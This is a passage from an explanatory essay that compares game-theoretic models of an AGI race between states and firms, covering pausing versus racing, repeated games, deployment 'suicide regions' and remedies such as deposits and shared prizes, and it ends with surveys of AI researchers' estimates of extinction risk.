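| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

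The percentages depend on an invented μ, so only the pattern is meaningful. Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

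*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety, and it also finds that more competitors mean more danger. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The "Doomsday" game involves the same fatalism, but without a prize for winning. A firm that credibly commits to caution can get its rivals to slow down too. Restricting computing power is less reliable, because in a market with few firms it may leave them with less to spend on safety. Governments can reduce the number of domestic competitors by merging companies, but this would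 still leave the United States and China competing with each other.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes no precautions if it is tied with the runner-up. In some cases, though, secrecy is more dangerous. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public.

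In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the model becomes Armstrong's. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little extra speed does more to improve the chance of winning. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Below that it was safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close gain little by cutting corners.

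The history of the atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast how long the work would take, and by 1944 the United States was spending 0.4% of its GDP on it. Ignorance of a rival's weakness can also drive a race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use both cases as illustrations, though the missile race fits only loosely because it was mainly a contest over numbers.

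If the same holds for AI, openness about capabilities does most good early, while nobody is sure how to build AGI, and most harm near the end. Inspections can still be useful, because an inspector checking an agreement needs to find out whether the other side is racing rather than how capable it is. A state in a one-shot model can't respond to what its rival does, but the authors note that where agreements are possible, information can help states by letting each make its conduct depend on the other's.

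They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and assumed, by analogy with research on military casualties, that autocracies mind less. A democracy then takes less care against an autocracy than it would against another democracy. Whether or not the assumption about autocracies is right, a state that takes the danger seriously will still skip some precautions when its rival doesn't take it seriously.

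### A choice between pausing and racing

Governments may not be able to adjust safety by small steps. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that a government's real decision is whether to pause the development of superintelligence or let it continue. They were answering critics who say a moratorium is against any state's self-interest. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and a third, Leonard Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Anyone can check the algebra, so these ties matter mostly for the choice of assumptions.

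Their model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, is the difference between winning safely and losing safely. It runs from 0, when it makes no difference who wins, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures the luck in the race. A low σ means that even a small lead almost guarantees victory.
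- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- The cost of loss of control, C, measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with a safe win, which is worth 1.

A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it. Let s be a state's own safety level, r its rival's, and w its chance of winning. Its expected payoff is

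w × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − w) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

Pausing lowers w because greater safety means slower progress, as in Armstrong's model. The leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ + r − s)/σ)), and otherwise the laggard wins. This is the same contest as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with σ equal to 1/m.

There are four thresholds, because each of the two states might pause in response to a pause or to a race. Let L be the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ measure the boost from racing. The last two columns use W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1 in the formulas.

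| Which state pauses, and when | C must be at least | Value with no gap | Value with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | W(1 − L)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.59 | Below 0 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | sW(1 − L)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | WL(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | sWL(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.86 | 16.38 |

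### Two equal states

Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds but don't print payoff tables. For two equal states, their formulas give the following payoffs, with the same values of W, s and σ:

| C | Mutual pause (R) | Racing alone (T) | Mutual race (P) | Pausing alone (S) | Game | Confidence in the rival's pause needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
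| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Trust dilemma | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Trust dilemma | 31% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony game | None |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at C = 1.59 and to a harmony game at C = 8.86. The first threshold is low because a state whose rival has paused can remove all risk of catastrophe by pausing too. If it races instead, it has an 82% chance of finishing first, made up of a 69% chance of winning safely and a 12% chance of catastrophe. Pausing lowers its chance of a safe win to 50%, which is worth accepting once a catastrophe is moderately worse than defeat.

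If a state's rival is racing, pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe much less. The risk falls only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably finish first and run the same risk. Pausing also cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%. Catastrophe must be very bad for a three-point reduction in risk to justify that loss.

Armstrong's definition of enmity helps interpret the values of C. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the largest risk of catastrophe that a state would accept to turn certain defeat into certain victory is W/(1 + C). That risk is 39% at C = 1.59 and 10% at C = 8.86. So two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma only if they would accept more than a 39% chance of catastrophe to avoid defeat, and most people who worry about extinction would refuse that gamble. This is the best argument in the paper's favour, but the states are in a harmony game only if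 they would also refuse a risk of just over 10%.

### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". Safe Harmony is the harmony game, and Trust is the trust dilemma. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, requires one state to be ahead of the other.

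A gap of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, so the leader remains the favourite even if only the laggard races. At this gap, for any C between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the other does. The laggard raises its chance of finishing first from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused leader. The probability of catastrophe is then about 6%. The leader could widen its lead again by racing, but that would raise the probability to 15%.

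If C is below 1.35, the leader would still pause if the laggard did, but the laggard won't, so both race. The laggard will match the leader's pause only if C is at least 3.56, more than twice the 1.59 that is enough when the two sides are equal. If the United States is ahead, a joint pause therefore depends mainly on how much Beijing fears loss of control. Beijing has less to lose by racing, so it would have to fear loss of control more than Washington does.

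But a lead can also make mutual pausing easier to reach. Between equals, distrust can keep a mutual race going until C reaches 8.86. With a gap of 0.2, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium once C passes 3.56, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause in any case and so has no reason to race out of distrust. This threshold is lowest, at 3.10, when the gap is about 0.13.

In this model, even a laggard far behind the leader races unless C is high enough. The value of C needed for it to match the leader's pause levels off at about 4.2 as the gap grows. If the laggard loses, it is no worse off for having raced, and its recklessness endangers the world only if it wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races between states, gives a different result. When the laggard is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, it doesn't use the risky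 technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### How the thresholds depend on the assumptions

The values 1.59 and 8.86 depend on the model's assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time for two equal states. The first two changes are among the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot. The two changes to the racing risk only put new values into their formulas, and the last four changes alter or extend the model.

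| Change | Prisoner's dilemma becomes trust dilemma at C = | Trust dilemma becomes harmony game at C = |
|---|---|---|
| None (W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| More luck in the race (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.58 | 21.27 |
| A paused state still runs a 5% risk | 2.00 | 6.30 |
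| A paused state builds nothing | 2.33 | Never |
| Every racer's system can cause a catastrophe, even if it loses | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Defeat is three times as bad (W = 3) | 6.77 | 28.59 |

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk themselves, after looking at expert surveys about AI in general, not about a race. A higher risk makes a state readier to match a rival's pause. It also makes the state readier to match a rival's race, because the model assumes that each increase in risk brings an equal increase in speed. If the risk doubled to 30% and racing brought no more speed than before, the thresholds would fall to 0.29 and 3.06. Whether more reckless developers are faster therefore matters as much as the risk itself, and nobody has measured whether they are.

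The authors also assume that a pause carries no risk, which the table shows to be a fairly harmless simplification. Their definition of a pause matters more. The chances of winning and losing add up to 1 even when both states pause, so someone always builds superintelligence, and a mutual pause is a race in which both take every precaution. This also seems inconsistent with their description of σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, since in the formula σ affects only who builds it first.

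In a real moratorium, a paused state would build nothing, so a rival that raced would be sure to finish first. If a lasting mutual halt is worth 0.5, the same as a mutual pause in the original model, the trust dilemma begins at C = 2.33, and there is no harmony game however bad a catastrophe would be. A state that stops alone still faces the full 15% risk and gives up any chance of winning, so it always does better to race if its rival is racing.

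That result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. The paper lists this among its limitations, because a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence. If each racing state's system has its own 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second racer adds almost as much danger as the first, and a state that pauses unilaterally removes that added danger. The harmony game then begins at C = 1.62, which is close to Tegmark's literal suicide race. Much of the disagreement over whether a state should ever pause unilaterally may be about whether a second project would add a new danger or merely replace the first.

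The choice between pausing and racing is a simplification too. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, more safety without a halt, might be the best choice in some circumstances. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model lets states choose safety on a sliding scale, and equal states that know each other's capabilities settle at a level of 2σ divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With σ = 0.1 and C = 2, each state chooses 0.6 and accepts a 40% risk, although the two could have sustained a full pause if the only alternative had been an outright race. Each side gains by slightly reducing its precautions, so inspectors would have to catch small breaches as well as large ones. When C is 4 or more, both choose complete safety without needing to trust each other, even though a mutual race is still possible at those values in the all-or-nothing version.

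Roussel and colleagues expect ignorance about a rival's capability to make a moratorium more stable, as Armstrong's findings suggest. But they plot σ at 0.1 and 0.2, which correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. These values lie on either side of the point where ignorance switched between helping and hurting in Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, so their guess may hold in only one of these cases. All these models also leave out time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which follows a race over time, points out that questions of observing rivals and coordinating with them can't arise in a static race like Armstrong's.

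The cap on W affects the argument for racing most directly. At W = 1 a safe defeat is worth 0, so even total subordination might be no worse than the status quo. An American official who fears permanent rule by an authoritarian rival would value defeat much lower. If W is 3, a safe defeat is worth −2, and the trust dilemma begins only at C = 6.77. The largest acceptable risk of catastrophe at that point is still 39%, because only the ratio between the two losses matters. A state that considers domination as bad as loss of control would race against an equal rival unless the risk of catastrophe from racing reached about 50%.

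In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state with the same fears could be in a trust dilemma at a risk of only 10%, because mutual restraint left neither side dominated. Here, a mutual pause still leaves each state with an even chance of being dominated, although the superintelligence would be safer. A pause therefore gives a frightened government little reason to stop unless it settles who will eventually build superintelligence and on what terms. Armstrong and colleagues suggested joint projects, shared technology and common aims as ways to reduce enmity. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such measures would lower W, and lowering W from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the C at which two equal states can sustain a pause.

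## Models in which the race unfolds over time

Roussel and colleagues think a game with many moves is more realistic than their one-shot model. Researchers have built several such games, and their results differ on how time affects a race. In some, the threat of future racing restrains both sides, but in one, both sides rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to be worse off as a result.

### Repetition and the threat of future racing

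Suppose two states face the prisoner's dilemma with the racers' payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0) again and again, with no known end. Each can adopt a "grim trigger": it holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is 0 for a state that cares only about the present and close to 1 for a very patient one. Mutual restraint pays R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks the agreement gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). It does better to keep the agreement if

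δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 0.5, so two states that value the next round at least half as much as this one can hold back indefinitely.

Abraham and colleagues point out that an agreement held together by the threat of punishment fails if both sides know when the game will end. They will race in the last round because no punishment can follow it. Since they will race then regardless, the threat of punishment can't deter them in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both sides are convinced that AGI will arrive by a certain date, the agreement could fail in a similar way.

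AGI raises a harder problem, because one win may end the game. Suppose a winner gets 4 in every later round and its rival can never punish it. At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30. Breaking it is worth 22 if the rival retaliates, but 40 if the state wins first. A state therefore breaks the agreement if it has more than a 44% chance of winning before its rival can respond. Patience helps little, because a patient state also values permanent victory more. A state will race if that chance is above 50%, however patient it is.

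Repetition can also create a dilemma that no single round contains, as in the game analysed in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, unsafe development earns more than safe development whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn 1 each, so a single round is a deadlock. But the risk of losing everything builds up over the race. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 each over the whole race, while two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better with safe play once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, even though unsafe development still earns more in each round.

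### A repeated game that AGI brings to an end

Abraham and colleagues built a repeated game around this one-time prize. In each round, two countries choose either a baseline path or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B from adopting it later. If either country was accelerating when AGI arrived, both lose c. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of building AGI before an accelerating rival.

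If the countries choose only once, accelerating against a restrained rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. It is never a harmony game, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole loss, so a country whose rival is accelerating can't reduce the danger by holding back.

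In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with some probability, h. Until then, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI, which also depend on who is racing. If T, R, P and S now stand for those interim returns, a grim trigger sustains restraint when

c + (R − P)(1 − h)/h > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(T − P).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the agreement, because it exposes itself to c and earns less in every later round of mutual racing. The right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds.

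For example, let A be 100, B 20, x 0.3 and c 10, and let the interim returns be the racers' 4, 3, 2 and 0. In a single game, a country gains 16 by accelerating, which exceeds the cost, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they can respond to each other, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62%. Even a country that thought acceleration harmless, and so set c to 0, would keep the agreement if that chance were below 18%. A round is the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond to it, so slow detection makes rounds longer and AGI more likely to arrive within one.

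The result that long timelines help sustain restraint assumes that mutual restraint has a higher payoff than mutual racing before AGI arrives. Tegmark's claim that tool AI delivers most of the benefits would support that assumption. An advocate of racing would say that faster progress brings greater benefits even before AGI. If restraint has a payoff of 2 in each round and racing has a payoff of 3, the agreement fails when the chance of AGI is below 12% a round, because the countries then expect to forgo the higher payoff for a long time.

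Two simplifications favour restraint. In the model, acceleration affects who builds AGI and how safely, but doesn't make it arrive sooner, and AGI is worth the same whenever it comes. Delay therefore gives up only the interim returns, and the model leaves out the argument that waiting postpones cures and growth. Other omissions could favour either restraint or acceleration. The authors mention that small accidents might provoke a public backlash that slows an accelerating country, and that a second mover might profit from the leader's work. They also cite evidence that the United States concentrates more on frontier models and China on spreading their use. If so, the two countries could have different interim returns from holding back, but the model gives them the same payoffs and beliefs about the risk.

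### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result by looking at the end of the race, when either state can deploy AGI. The leader deploys first and pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI works safely and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share, f. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

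- Leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: fπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both. A state that compares leading with following can cancel it, so leading is better whenever V exceeds the preemption threshold:

I / [(1 − 2f)π].

D doesn't appear in this threshold, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision. It does affect whether deployment is worth anything to the leader, which requires V to exceed the survival threshold:

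[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − f)π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. With a 90% chance of success, a follower's share of 0.2, a cost of 1 and damage of 20, the preemption threshold is 1.85 and the survival threshold is 4.17. If AGI is worth 3, the leader's expected payoff is −0.84 and the follower's is −1.46. Both states rush because the leader expects to lose less than the follower. Doubling the damage to 40 raises the survival threshold to 6.94 but leaves the preemption threshold unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

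Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct condition for the region to exist, D > fI/[(1 − 2f)(1 − π)]. In the example, any damage above 3.33 is enough. The condition printed in Tan's paper includes V and doesn't follow from the two thresholds, but this error doesn't affect the main result.

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a state that refrains from a first strike survives if its rival also refrains, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In his model, a state that holds back from deploying AGI has no such protection, because its rival deploys instead and exposes both states to the same risk.

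The argument becomes stronger if each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a state believes that its AGI has a 90% chance of working safely and its rival's only 80%. Deploying first then reduces the expected damage by a tenth of D, or 2 in the example. If the follower gets no share of the prize, that reduction exceeds the cost of deployment, and the state would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people most afraid of catastrophe may be the keenest to race.

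### What changes if both states can wait

Tan's comparison has no option in which nobody deploys. He says that his model treats the rival's acceleration as the default, and that Abraham and colleagues study an earlier stage, when states can still choose whether to race. Under Tan's default, a state expects catastrophe to be equally likely whatever it does, so the damage cancels out of its decision.

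Adding a payoff of 0 for the case where both states wait turns Tan's example into an ordinary two-by-two game. The table assumes that if both rush, each has an even chance of deploying first.

| Value of AGI | Both wait (R) | Deploy alone (T) | Both rush (P) | Wait alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.28 | −2.05 | −1.82 | Harmony game |
| 3 | 0 | −0.84 | −1.15 | −1.46 | Trust dilemma |
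| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 | −1.10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7 | 0 | 2.04 | 0.65 | −0.74 | Deadlock |

The suicide region and the trust dilemma cover the same range of values, from 1.85 to 4.17. At a value of 3, a state should wait if it is more than 27% confident that its rival will. If the damage doubles to 40, that threshold falls to 10%. So where an agreement is possible, a worse catastrophe makes it easier to reach.

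The table also shows how an agreement could weaken. If the value of AGI rises from 3 to 5 and safety does not improve, a trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above 5.56, the game becomes a deadlock. A planner who added up the two states' payoffs would also deploy above that value, but this sum leaves out the harm a global catastrophe would do to everyone else.

Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to do little to slow the race, because raising the estimate of D does not change the preemption threshold. But in a trust dilemma, greater fear of catastrophe reduces the trust a state needs before it will wait. An accident would probably also change beliefs about π, the chance of success, which does affect Tan's threshold. If the estimate of π fell from 90% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 1.85 to 3.33, and a state would no longer rush to deploy an AGI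 worth 3.

### Deposits, shared prizes and a matchmaker

Since Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, his remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that the leader must post before it deploys. Because only the leader pays it, the deposit doesn't cancel out. If the follower gets no share of the prize, a deposit of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, makes the leader wait as long as the planner would. Tan admits that no company or state could post that much. But any smaller deposit would still narrow the suicide region, and the full rule could apply to survivable disasters.

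The required deposit may be smaller than he suggests. His formula assumes the leader loses the deposit only if its AGI fails, but in the scheme he describes, it loses the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the penalty is certain, the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, which in the example is 4 instead of 40. A smaller deposit still leaves the problem of who would collect it from Washington or Beijing.

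Tan's other remedy is to share the prize through a treaty, which could include a windfall clause committing the winner to pass on part of its gains. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% would close the suicide region, and at an equal split nobody would gain by going first. A state that fears subjection more than poverty would still have to trust the winner to keep its promise when it might be strong enough to break it.

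He recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize. Monitoring has opposite effects early and late in the race. Early on, it lets the leader see that its rival is far from AGI, so the leader can stop worrying about preemption and work on safety. Later, it lets the laggard see that the leader is close to deploying, and the laggard may rush out an unsafe system. A guaranteed share of the prize gives the laggard less reason to rush.

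Kapelko objects that these remedies need an authority able to coerce the racers, and no such authority exists above states. He proposes instead a voluntary matchmaker that helps AI laboratories pool computing power, data and research that doesn't compete directly. Such deals are valuable but hard to arrange, so laboratories would pay a fee. A laboratory that found a partner through the matchmaker and then avoided the fee would lose access to later deals. Because the deals also speed up the race, the matchmaker charges a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others, and spends it on alignment research. As safety improves, the survival threshold falls until it meets the preemption threshold and the suicide region disappears.

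In Tan's example, the chance of success would have to rise from 90% to 98.3%. If the follower gets nothing, the region never closes completely while any risk remains, so the scheme works least well in the winner-takes-all race that prompted it. Kapelko identifies another weakness, that alignment research can also improve capabilities. If too much of the fund ends up doing so, more deals only bring AGI closer. Even if none of it does, doubling the flow of deals may shorten the wait by less than a third. The proposal also concerns laboratories, and American and Chinese ones could hardly pool their computing power without their governments' consent.

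### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the players slow down, stop and start again at any moment. Each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, stays the same or grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g, exactly along the threshold.

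A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. A firm that paces gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time. If its rival paces too, that costs it (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. If its rival keeps racing, it costs (1 − g)α. The result depends on how the hazard compares with these two numbers:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind studied keeps them pacing for good.
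- If it lies between the two numbers, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a plan to race in all circumstances is not.

The paper's example of the middle case uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a hazard that stays constant above the threshold. Payoffs are per unit of initial profit, for two firms that both start at the threshold.

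| Hazard | Both pace for ever | Both race for ever | Equilibria if firms see each other at once | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing | Any |

At a hazard of 0.3 both firms prefer to race together, which is a deadlock, while at 0.6 and 0.9 they face a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma does not arise, because a firm that breaks away from a level start can't stay ahead of a rival that responds at once. It therefore has no chance to race alone, and so no temptation to break away.

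Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms then give up less by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.6 is high enough to rule out racing. Closer rivalry also favours pacing, even though enmity makes Armstrong's one-shot race more dangerous. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because two firms that advance together then gain almost nothing. They therefore lose little by not racing, provided neither can win outright.

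Cooperation is harder when one firm starts ahead. Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it draws level, while a leader on the threshold develops at the safe speed and lets it catch up. The follower adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. For Washington, pacing would mean giving up the American lead. The leader will slow down only if the follower will also pace once it catches up. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down for a rival that never stops racing, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing regardless of what the follower does, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and safety would take too long to catch up.

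### Seeing a rival's progress too late

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before a firm's new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for the length of the lag. Its rival starts racing too when it finds out, but can't close the gap because both firms are then at full speed.

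At a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.61 units of time, in which a secret racer could build a lead that raised its profit 84% above the pacing level. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because a firm would prefer to keep to the threshold even if it knew its rival would never punish it. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with no lag. Openness about internal models therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. The paper proposes placing an outside evaluator inside each company to provide this openness.

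But openness doesn't guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag and however high the hazard. If two firms are level and one always races, the racer alone determines how far the frontier lies above the threshold, so the other can't lower the risk by slowing down, which is the same fatalism as in Tan's model.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, a firm that stops can't restart, and stopping removes all further risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the capability level at which the extra profit from continuing no longer outweighs the risk. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

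The result also depends on trust, meaning a firm's confidence that its rival is rational and would not race regardless of what happened. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. In that middle range, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but detection helps once it is fast enough. An American official who is convinced that Beijing will never stop, or a Chinese official who believes the same of Washington, is in the position of a firm with little trust.

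Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players also counted the harm to society, as a government might. But pacing could also be harder for governments, because a state can hide a military project for longer than a company can keep a product off the market, and it may be racing more for control over its rival than for income.

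### Assumptions that divide the models

All these models include a danger common to both players, so that alone can't explain why their conclusions differ.

| Model | Can a player's restraint lead its rival to hold back? | Can one success end the race? | Does a greater danger favour restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes, if the rival would punish a breach | Yes | Yes |
| Tan | No | Yes | Not if only the damage grows |
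| *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, once the rival sees it | No | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, immediately or after a lag | No | Yes |

Tan's follower and a firm in *Racing to Ruin* face much the same danger, since in both models only the leading system can cause the disaster. They behave differently because the firm expects its rival to stop when it does, while Tan's follower expects its rival to deploy. Tan's result gives a government no evidence that its rival can't be restrained, because he assumed that at the start.

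The models also differ on whether winning is final. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races secretly gains a larger profit, but its rival survives and can race back, so the firm always has some reason to fear retaliation. If the first AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage, a state that could build it before its rival noticed the breach would have little to fear from retaliation. Abraham and colleagues allow for a final prize and still find that restraint can last, but in their model a breach doesn't bring AGI any sooner.

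The models may describe different stages of the same race. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to be rational until further safety work is worth less than the advantage of moving first. If so, the agreement in Abraham and colleagues' model would come early in the race, and the rush in Tan's model would come at the end. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the terms for deploying AGI, including what the loser receives, while both still think AGI is far enough away to wait.

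## Surveys, incidents and measurements that bear on the payoffs

The formal models mostly use invented numbers. Surveys of researchers, the accidents of 2026 and comparisons of American and Chinese systems can replace some of these with rough estimates, though hardly any of this evidence measures exactly the quantities in the models.

### What AI researchers say about the risk

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project, has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Some participants estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%, but estimates varied widely. *Large language models put existential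 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that, among the 1,321 researchers who saw this wording, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70% and the mean was 16.2%.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, 2,052 of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the risk had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The answers predate the incidents of 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample.

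Critics often suspect that worried people are more likely to answer such a survey. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation didn't mention risk, that it paid participants, and that about 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. The most convincing check is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the participation of AI safety enthusiasts can't explain the 2023 result. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% in the following round, which leaves more room for bias.

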